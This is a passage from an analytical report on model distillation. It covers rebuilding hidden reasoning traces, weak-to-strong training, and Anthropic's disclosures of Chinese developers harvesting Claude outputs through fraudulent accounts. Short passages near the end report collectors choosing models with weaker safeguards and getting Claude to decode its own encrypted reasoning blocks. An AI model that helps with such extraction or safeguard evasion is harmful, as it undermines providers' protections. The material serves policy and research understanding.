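| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces, rebuilt using the weak open model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
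| GPT-5.4 mini traces, rebuilt using R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |

Training directly on answers and summaries made the student much worse. Javaheri and colleagues also found that unexpanded summaries did harm, but the effect here was larger. Training on the weak open model's traces made the student worse too. But traces from an expander trained on the same weak model improved the student on MATH500 and JEEBench, so the stored outputs of GPT-5.4 mini must have supplied something the weak model lacked.

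The table also contains the closest thing to a test of how the usefulness of stored outputs changes as tools improve. Both rebuilt rows use the same teacher outputs and differ only in the open model behind the expander. Replacing the weak model with R1 raised the JEEBench score from 31.6 to 43.7 with no new queries to GPT-5.4 mini.

But training on R1's own traces also raised the student's score to 43.7, without the archive. R1's traces did better than the rebuilt ones on programming, and the archive helped only on MATH500, by about four points. A second student, from the Llama family, did better with R1's own traces on both MATH500 and JEEBench. R1 solves about as many of these problems as GPT-5.4 mini does, so by the time the collector had a model good enough to exploit the archive fully, that model could mostly replace the archive. Zhang and colleagues expect rebuilding to help most when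 the hidden teacher is much stronger than any model the collector can run.

An archive is also more useful if it includes summaries as well as answers. With R1 as the teacher and the weak model behind the expander, the Qwen student scored 36.3 per cent on JEEBench after training on traces rebuilt with summaries, and 29.7 per cent after training on traces rebuilt from answers alone. The untrained student scored 28.3 per cent. The default output of Anthropic's newest models comes without a summary, so an archive of it would be the less useful kind.

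A collector also cannot enlarge the stored dataset once the provider has withdrawn the teacher. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000, the student's MATH500 score rose from 67.0 to 80.8 per cent. Ten thousand queries cost them $173, so a collector who expects to want more data later has little reason to economise.

### The laboratories' comparisons

Anthropic and OpenAI have published results that seem to point the other way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes new measures to keep rivals from collecting Claude's outputs. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives Anthropic's figures for what a rival loses without the full traces. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of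 500 repairs to real software projects. With summarised traces it scored 71.8 per cent, or 43 fewer repairs. 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't work out how much of the benefit survived in the summaries.

OpenAI followed on 20 November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either exact traces or summaries with final answers. The copies trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei adds that they did better on coding and defensive security work after fine-tuning and "lightweight reinforcement learning". This partly answers Javaheri and colleagues' objection that earlier evaluations stopped before any reinforcement learning.

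Both companies have an interest in showing that hidden traces are worth hiding, but an independent study found an effect in the same direction. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) took about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models shorten them to between 9 and 21 per cent of their length. They then fine-tuned students of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters on either the full or the shortened traces, without reinforcement learning. Students trained on full traces scored higher in every pairing of teacher and student. In one typical case, a student with 9 billion parameters scored 86.6 per cent with full traces and 83.4 or 81.7 per cent with shortened ones, depending on which model had shortened them.

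### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the groups compared different things. Griot and colleagues trained their student models on unaltered summaries and, according to press accounts, so did the laboratories. Javaheri and colleagues also got no lasting benefit from summaries in that form. Their claim concerns summaries that an expander has first written out in full, which neither laboratory is reported to have tried. Anthropic's 8.6 points therefore measure what a collector would lose by training on unexpanded summaries. Expanding them first might reduce the loss, but nobody has measured by how much on that test.

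How much reasoning the output reveals also depends on the task. In a maths problem, the written answer already contains most of the steps, and an expander can fill in the algebra between them. A coding agent reads files, runs tests and revises its approach, and its reasons for opening one file and ignoring another may appear only in the hidden trace. Javaheri and colleagues expect rebuilding to work for coding agents too, because many of their intermediate outputs are visible, but they tested it only in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' programming scores are discouraging but hard to interpret. Even R1's real traces raised their Qwen student's LiveCodeBench score by only four points and lowered their Llama student's, so the students or the format of the training data were part of the problem.

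Size might matter because a stronger student has less to learn from a summary. The Llama student began at about 2 per cent and could gain from almost any competent worked solution. A model that can repair seven in ten software faults already knows the standard methods, and the detail that a summary omits may be what it still needs to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Griot and colleagues found that the advantage of full traces did not grow steadily with the student's size. It was larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama than for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen.

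The amount of reinforcement learning probably matters more. The student trained on rebuilt traces caught up only during that stage, and OpenAI's version of it was light. Checking a maths answer takes a moment, but each attempt at an agent's task can require running a whole software project. A developer short of computing power would therefore gain more from exact traces than one who can afford lengthy reinforcement learning. More training does not guarantee equality, though. After the second round in the Qwen and Llama experiment, the student with full traces was again slightly ahead on the harder tests, scoring 26.1 per cent against 23.5 on Minerva and 22.4 against 20.6 on MATH500.

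### An unchanged archive and better methods

These experiments support a modest version of the claim that later methods can extract more from stored text. An archive that looks nearly useless after simple fine-tuning can be as useful as the full traces once its owner adds an expander and reinforcement learning. It becomes more useful whenever the owner gets a better expander or can run more reinforcement learning on the student model.

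The same improvements also help a developer who has no archive. Better open models write good traces of their own, as R1 did, and reinforcement learning can reach many solutions without a teacher. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 72.6 per cent with reinforcement learning alone and 73.1 per cent with distillation first, although distillation first gained the Llama student six points. An archive's later value is therefore the difference between what a student can learn with it and without it, and both are growing. The archive keeps its value longest for problems that neither an available open model nor the student's own practice can solve.

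If a summary omits the observation that made a solution possible, the expander cannot recover it and has to invent a replacement. In mathematics or programming, reinforcement learning can filter out replacements that lead to wrong answers. But legal advice and decisions about which experiment to run next often have no such check, so the student may learn reasoning that sounds right but is wrong.

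Providers can't remove the risk by taking the reasoning out of answers either. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. Leaving out steps would hinder anyone trying to copy the model, but it would also make the proof useless to the mathematician. Future archives will therefore still contain a good deal of reasoning in the answers, whatever providers do with summaries.

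Experiments on a student with 3 billion parameters can't show how far any of this applies to frontier models. Javaheri and colleagues stopped at that size because they lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on anything larger, and they avoided the providers' most capable models partly for safety reasons. Their expander had to fill gaps in school and competition maths. It is unclear whether a model weaker than the teacher could fill the gaps in a summary of several hours' work on a software project, or whether a student already close to the frontier would gain from the attempt.

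The two groups also have not tested how the age of the outputs affects their value. They collected outputs and trained on them within the same project, so none of their archives was tested against a later generation of models. A direct test would use outputs saved a year or two ago and train two copies of a current large model on long coding tasks, one with the archive and one without it. Both copies would need the same amount of reinforcement learning, because otherwise the extra training could explain the archive's apparent advantage.

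## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's stored outputs

The longer someone stores a model's outputs, the more likely it is that the model they want to train is already stronger than the one that produced them. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model by then. Researchers have studied both problems, but nearly always with teacher models they could still run.

### Stored text and a teacher that still answers

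Off-policy distillation trains the student on text the teacher has already written. For a prompt x and a stored answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

L_off = −Σ log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_S is the probability the student gives to the token y_t, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole answer. Everything in this formula comes from the archive or from the student. A collector who also saved the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match those, but only at points in the teacher's own text.

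When the student is used, however, it has to continue its own text. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main limitation of the off-policy method. If the student makes an algebra mistake on its third line, it must continue from a line the teacher never wrote, and the archive contains no example of how to recover.

On-policy distillation reverses the roles, so that the student writes and the teacher scores every token. In the version that Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, training minimises

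L_on = E[ Σ KL( π_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where E is the average over answers y that the student itself produces, and π_T is the teacher's set of probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are:

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ π_S(v) log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) )

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the student has just written a wrong step and gives "therefore" a probability of 90 per cent and "wait" 10 per cent. The teacher, given the same lines, would put the figures at 10 and 90. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, and training pushes the student towards "wait". If the two agreed, it would be zero.

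The calculation requires the teacher's probabilities at that exact point in the student's text, and nobody can collect these for a student that doesn't exist yet. With only two plausible tokens at each of 100 positions, the student could write about 10^30 different texts.

A collector who already has the student model can partly reproduce on-policy distillation with stored outputs. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes an offline version in which the student writes all its attempts in one batch, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses the stored scores. But those scores are tied to one student. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps a condition from earlier work that the teacher scoring the attempts must also have written the text used for the student's initial fine-tuning, and its models all split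 text into the same tokens. A model built two years later would write different attempts and might split them into different tokens.

Another way around the problem is to train a substitute for the teacher. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes a Microsoft Research method called GAD, in which a second model learns to tell the student's outputs from the teacher's, and its judgments are used as feedback for the student. Stored answers could in principle serve as the teacher's outputs. But this method rewards the student for resembling the teacher, which is of little use if the student is already better.

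### How much the live teacher adds

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on a student model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on text from larger Qwen3 models, then continued training from that point in two separate ways. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school pupils, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

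| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Off-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Off-policy distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

In the AIME 2024 results that *What "Distillation" Actually Does* reports, on-policy distillation started from the off-policy student and raised its score from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent. The paper compares the two scores as if the methods were alternatives, but the 19.4-point difference is what a live teacher added to a student that had already learned from the teacher's text. Somebody with an archive and no teacher could still use reinforcement learning for the second stage. On these figures, their student would score 6.8 points lower than one trained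 with a live teacher, and they would use ten times as many GPU hours on that stage.

Yang and colleagues also report that on-policy distillation increased the number of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. This is weak evidence, because the increase was only one problem on each year's 30-problem test.

The advantage of a live teacher can be much smaller. Yu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter student that had no such training. The student's average over four competition tests rose from 17.0 per cent to 45.7 per cent with fine-tuning on the teacher's text and to 46.5 per cent with on-policy distillation. On programming, fine-tuning on text scored a point higher. For this pair, stored outputs would have been nearly as useful as access to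 the live teacher.

In mathematics both students stopped just short of the teacher, which scored 48.8 per cent. The teacher was weaker than the students only in size, and was far better at mathematics at the start. When the student starts out better than the teacher, the same ceiling is a reason not to distil at all. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that the on-policy loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The off-policy loss, averaged over enough answers, has the same minimum. Training a better student perfectly on either loss therefore makes it worse, because it ends up only as good as its teacher.

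### Students that do better than their teachers

In practice, training is never perfect, and sometimes this helps. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned strong OpenAI models on labels produced by much weaker ones. They were interested in how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but the set-up also resembles a new model trained on an old archive. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

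PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling, since (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap on 22 language tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, strong models usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent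 for the largest difference in strength between teacher and student.

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong model could already do these tasks, and the labels mainly brought out that ability. This limits what the result means for an archive, because a developer who only needs to bring out an existing ability has easier ways to do it. They found that, on several of the language tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

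Training on more weak labels sometimes made the student worse. On the chatbot task, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) has since proved, for the much simpler case of linear regression, that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can outperform it, and that the number of teacher-labelled examples alone can cause this.

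Another option is to remove the mistakes before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's label is correct, then gives the student only the labels the network rates most highly. But the network relies on the teacher's internal representation of the answer, which an archive of API outputs does not contain, so the archive's owner would have to judge each answer from its text.

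### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a use for weak answers that doesn't require the student to copy them. They gave the student pairs of answers to the same prompt and trained it to prefer the better one. In its simplest form, this training minimises

L_pref = −[ log π_S(y_c | x) − log π_S(y_r | x) ]

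where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Their hypothesis is that the student learns the direction that leads from the worse answer to the better, and can go further in that direction than the better answer went.

A small experiment with bold headings shows the effect. A Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer at first, and 4.4 after fine-tuning on answers with three. When Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading. That was far more than anything in its training data, and too many to be useful.

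The gains were more modest on ordinary measures of ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 63.9 per cent on eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning on answers from weaker models lowered the average to 56.1, while preference training on pairs built from the same answers raised it slightly, to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues ran a larger test on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly published model that averaged 57.2 per cent on eleven benchmarks. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4 per cent. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, had raised it to 63.0 per cent.

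The 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 per cent, so it was not really weaker than the student. When the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was 11.4 points worse than the student, the gain shrank to 2.1 points. The method therefore seems to work best when the teacher is near the student's level, and the model that produced an archive will not stay near the level of new students for long.

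To build such pairs, the owner of an archive needs answers to the same prompts from two models of different quality. A collector who sent one set of prompts to successive versions of a provider's model would have them. Another option is to use the new model's own answer as the chosen one and the archived answer as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a smaller Llama model, and the average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The archive then supplies only the rejected answers, which any small model can produce on demand.

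Their theoretical analysis also suggests that the benefit fades as students improve. It treats each model as a simple classifier and gives it a score α between −1 and 1 for how closely it matches a perfect one. For a student with score α₀, a chosen teacher α_c and a rejected teacher α_r, training helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀n > 0

where n measures how far the difference between the two teachers pushes the student towards errors it already makes. Take teachers with scores of 0.5 and 0.3, which classify about 67 and 60 per cent of examples correctly. For a student at 0.6 (about 70 per cent correct), the useful part is 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128. For a student at 0.95 (about 90 per cent correct), it is 0.2 × 0.0975, or about 0.02, less than a sixth as much. The harmful part is meanwhile multiplied by a larger α₀. In models with many parameters n is usually close to zero, which is why Geng and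 colleagues can prove that most pairs of teachers help, but the same pair helps a strong student less.

### Methods that need the old model itself

According to *Allspark* (2026), recent methods that use a weak model to teach a strong one often transfer a change the weak model has learned instead of its whole behaviour. Two of these methods achieve larger gains than Geng and colleagues did with their truly weak pairs, but neither can run on stored text.

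Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student using two smaller models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. For each possible next token, they subtracted the 0.6-billion model's score from the 4-billion model's and added the difference to the student's score. They then distilled the student towards these combined scores. Its average on the mathematics tests rose from 17.0 to 23.0 per cent, although the two smaller models scored only 14.9 and 1.7 per cent.

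Park and colleagues used a weak teacher to speed up a stronger student's reinforcement learning. At each token they compared the teacher's scores before and after its own reinforcement learning, which gave a direction d. They then changed the student's update g to

g + λ(d·g)d

where d·g is the extent to which the update already points along d, and λ sets the strength of the effect. If the student's own rewards push it the way the teacher went, it moves faster that way. If they push it in the opposite direction, it moves faster in that one. The formula never creates an update where the student's rewards call for none, so it does not impose the teacher's ceiling. Students reached the teacher's level with 33 to 67 per cent fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, and then passed it.

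In both cases the weak models have to score text that the student has just written, so the developer needs the models themselves, not just their stored outputs. Laboratories can use their own models for this. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the teachers in current training are usually no bigger than the student. Many are specialised versions of the same base model, and the developers of GLM-5 used an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to restore abilities that later stages had weakened. A developer can also download an open-weight model and use it as a teacher indefinitely. Developers have to rely on stored outputs only for closed models, so losing access to the live teacher mainly affects those who copy from a rival's API.

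### Distillation compared with ordinary training

If a developer has enough other data, even a good teacher may add nothing. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. The loss in this formula measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens in the ordinary way, it is

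L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable, and the other letters are constants. For a student distilled from a teacher whose loss is L_T, the formula becomes

L_S = L_T + m(A/N^α′ + B/D^β′)^γ′

where m is a positive factor that depends on how the teacher's ability compares with the student's. As the student and its data grow, ordinary training approaches E, whereas distillation approaches L_T, which can't be lower than E. If E were 1.8 and the teacher's loss 2.2, a large enough student would do better without the teacher. (Some students in the experiments did beat their teachers. The formula can't represent this, since its second term is always positive, so L_T is only an approximate floor.)

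Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation used less computation than ordinary training only if the student's training stayed below a certain size and the teacher already existed or had another use. A developer with an archive of outputs already meets the second condition. Their most favourable scenario, which doesn't count the teacher's computation, is close to the position of a developer who has stored all the teacher's probabilities. Even then, ordinary training caught up given enough computation, and the amount needed grew with the size of the student. A developer with a huge model and little data of its own could therefore benefit from an old teacher for longer than a developer with a small model.

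Beyond a certain point, stronger teachers produced worse students, because the students could no longer imitate them well. An archive of outputs from the best model of its time may therefore be more useful for training a later, stronger student than it was for training students of that time, though there are few other ways in which an archive could improve with age.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, give weak teachers a more useful role. They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using each of 24 teachers in turn, and divided its loss between real text and the teacher's probabilities:

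L = (1 − a) L_text + a L_teacher

With a set to about 0.2, so that real text dominated, even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.3 per cent, or about half a percentage point on a baseline of 40.1. However, the student became slightly worse at predicting text of the kind it had trained on. The two weakest teachers lowered its scores on every measure. The largest benchmark improvement, 4.3 per cent, came from a teacher of the student's size, trained on six times as much text.

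Both groups used the teacher's full probabilities, which an archive of plain text lacks. Both also studied pretraining, whereas developers mostly use API outputs in later stages of training. Their results make it plausible that a weaker model's outputs can help a stronger one when mixed with plenty of other data, but don't show that the help would be large or that stored answers alone could provide it.

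### What a stronger model cannot write for itself

A more general argument against keeping old answers is that a developer has to find the mistakes in them and correct or rewrite the faulty ones to make good use of them, and a model able to do that could usually have written better answers from the start. If this is right, the only parts of a weaker model's archive that keep their value are those no model can produce for itself, such as real users' prompts, results from outside tools, and records of work in real environments.

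The argument depends on judging an answer being about as hard as writing one. That may well be true of legal opinions and research plans, since reliably spotting their flaws takes most of the knowledge needed to write a good one. In Geng and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-4o compared the answers of the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models and judged the larger model's better about four times in five. An owner who used GPT-4o to pick the better answer to each prompt would therefore have a stronger set than either model's alone. But a developer with access to GPT-4o could simply ask it for the answers.

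When a program can check answers, checking them can cost far less than producing them. The program can test stored code, or compare a final answer with a known one, without being able to solve the problem. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a new correct answer costs c/p on average. Suppose an attempt at a hard programming problem costs 50 cents. With a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each solution costs $500, so an archive of 10,000 verified solutions saves about $5 million. With a later model that succeeds half the time, each solution costs $1, so the same archive saves $10,000, less the cost of checking. As models improve, the saving disappears on most problems, but it remains large where the new model still almost always fails and the old one happened to succeed.

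To train the flagship Qwen3 models, Yang and colleagues first had an older model, QwQ-32B, attempt each problem several times. They discarded wrong answers, guesses and repetitive reasoning, and trained the new models on a selection of what remained. They kept this first training stage short, with as few examples as possible, so as not to restrict what the models could learn afterwards. Reinforcement learning then raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent, above QwQ-32B's 79.5. Because Yang and colleagues still had QwQ-32B and could generate new text as needed, the example is better evidence for reusing older models' answers than for storing them for years.

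The other half of the argument, that real prompts and tool results keep their value, also needs qualifying, because developers have learned to simulate some of this material. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does*, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 using artificial tool environments and simulated users, and kept only the sessions that a judging model rated successful. The survey concludes that records of AI agents at work are most useful to a developer that doesn't yet have its own users. Its example is Cursor, a programming-tool maker, which trained an open-weight Kimi model on its own customers' coding sessions and so didn't need to collect sessions from another model.

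Stored tool results have the same weakness as stored text because they only record what happened after the commands the old model chose. If a newer model runs a different test or opens a different file, the archive has no result for it. A developer who kept the software project and its tests can run the new model in that project and get results for whatever the model does. Records are worth keeping only for situations nobody can recreate, such as a server failure on a particular night or a website that has since changed.

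Little of this durable material comes from the provider. Customers write the prompts, and their own programs run the tools and send back the results. In a campaign to copy a model, the collector usually invents the prompts, so the archive contains few questions from real users unless the collector got them from a reseller or a published log. A provider can therefore make the answers less valuable by changing what its API returns, but it does not control the parts of an archive likely to stay useful longest.

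The argument doesn't apply to a developer whose own model is still weaker than the model that produced the archive. *What "Distillation" Actually Does* cites DeepSeek's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, where training on text from its R1 model beat reinforcement learning from scratch by 25 points. It also cites a study in which training on 920 examples outdid several models of that size trained by reinforcement learning alone. An archive that has become useless to the leading laboratories could still bring similar gains to a developer several steps behind them. As with rebuilt reasoning traces, though, a good enough open-weight model could largely replace the archive, and it could also score the student's attempts.

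## The MiniMax campaign and how fast collected outputs go out of date

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models in over 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, which let it see how a collector reacts when a better model becomes available.

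MiniMax had been collecting examples of Claude writing software and using outside tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic spotted the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the attribution against MiniMax's public product plans.

### What the switch to a new model shows

MiniMax evidently preferred the new model's answers for much of its work, and it had prompts ready to send. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the speed of the switch as a sign that Chinese developers follow US releases closely and adapt to them.

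But MiniMax was choosing where to get its next answers, not whether to keep the ones it already had. A developer that can query either of two models will usually query the better one, even if it still trains on every answer it has stored. Nobody outside MiniMax knows whether it discarded the earlier answers or used both sets.

More than half the traffic also did not move, and Anthropic does not say why. MiniMax may have wanted to finish datasets it had started, or the older model may have been good enough for some tasks.

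How soon MiniMax used the outputs is also unclear, because Anthropic named neither the Claude model nor the MiniMax model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates Claude Opus 4.5 to 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates MiniMax M2.5 to 12 February. If MiniMax switched to Opus 4.5 while preparing M2.5, it had eleven weeks to use the new outputs. If it switched to Opus 4.6, it had one week, which is hardly enough to train on them, so most would have had to wait for the next MiniMax model. Both pairings are guesses, but even the slower one would mean storing outputs only for months.

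### The campaigns disclosed in September 2026

The collecting continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Writing out its reasoning, to train Qwen models |
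| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answering Kimi customers' requests, with some answers saved for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Answering DeepSeek customers' requests, and supplying reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaning up collected reasoning and grading answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Answering saved requests from Xiaomi's own users |

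These totals include only what Anthropic detected. In June it had attributed 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June to Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a think tank's summary of the disclosures. Part of the later increase may therefore reflect better detection.

Zhipu's campaign shows that collectors do not always want the newest model. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity work from Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers, which required live access to Opus 4.6 rather than an archive of its outputs. Alibaba collected from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between May and July,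 even though Zhipu was already using Opus 4.8 in June.

Xiaomi kept an archive of its own users' sessions, containing their requests and its own model's responses. It then ran the sessions through Claude to get better training data. The stored requests remained useful even though Xiaomi wanted new answers to them.

Moonshot came closer to harvesting in the cryptographic sense. It secretly passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers. It saved at least some of these exchanges with their encrypted reasoning blocks, and later got Claude to turn the blocks back into readable text in new sessions. Unlike the developers who posted session logs on public sites, Moonshot stored the blocks to exploit them. Anthropic doesn't report how long Moonshot kept them, but nothing in the account suggests that the company was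 waiting for a future technology.

Other developers obtained transcripts that somebody else had stored. SenseTime bought them from data vendors, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

### How much distillation helps

Most published estimates of the benefit start from the amount of text. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article responding to Anthropic's February disclosure. His assumption gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, most of them MiniMax's. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens.

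Lambert concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He also warned that quantity is a crude measure. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so a developer has to experiment with the outputs it has collected before it can benefit from them.

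CNAS thinks the benefit is large. It points out that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market have invested heavily in distillation, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. This is a good argument that the outputs are worth more than they cost, but it does not show that they account for much of the companies' progress. A company would also buy cheap data that brought only a modest improvement.

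CNAS also notes that China has relatively few companies that supply expert-written training data, and infers that its developers may depend on American models instead. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, draws the opposite conclusion. US developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren argues that Chinese developers prefer models because models are far cheaper and give much of the same quality. China has plenty of experts, so a domestic industry could grow quickly if developers needed one. Beren's company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, so Beren knows the practice first-hand and has an interest in defending it.

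The evidence can't settle the dispute. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the collected data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Benchmark scores are not enough, since the developers of a Chinese model that does well on coding may have copied that skill or concentrated on it. SCSP also accepts that a shrinking gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show why it is shrinking.

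Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a rough estimate, based on mixed evidence, that distillation could reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Tenfold is roughly the advantage in computing power that the leading US companies have over many of their Chinese competitors. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models perform nearly as well as the larger models behind them on some tests, but are weaker at recalling facts.

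Epoch AI says DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with only about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each). MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures in the September disclosure.

If a few billion tokens provide much of the benefit, MiniMax may have needed only a small part of what it collected. The rest could serve as a reserve, but a poor one if it mostly covered the same skills.

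### Where the benefit comes in training

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a student model has learned from the collected text. Beren argues that developers use this text mainly to give a model a start on difficult problems, and that the large improvements come later, from reinforcement learning. Even this start is optional, since DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model from a base model using reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently.

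Lambert reached a similar view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from the summer of 2026. Distillation had mattered more before developers expanded reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounted for more of a model's final performance. It still helps when developers move into a subject they have not worked on before. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies were far ahead.

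A developer may still have the original file of physics answers a year later, but by then its model has probably already learned anything it could gain from them.

Lambert also observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of two leading open datasets struggled to improve their results by switching to the strongest available models, and sometimes a smaller model worked better. This is a weak reason to keep an old archive, because a suitable small teacher may be free to download.

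### Whether prompts or answers are scarce

Lambert says that getting good prompts is often the hardest part of building a dataset, especially prompts that come with a software environment where a model can practise. Beren agrees that the environments and the programs that check answers are usually the bottleneck. If they are right, the problems are the valuable part of an archive, and its owner can have any good model write new answers.

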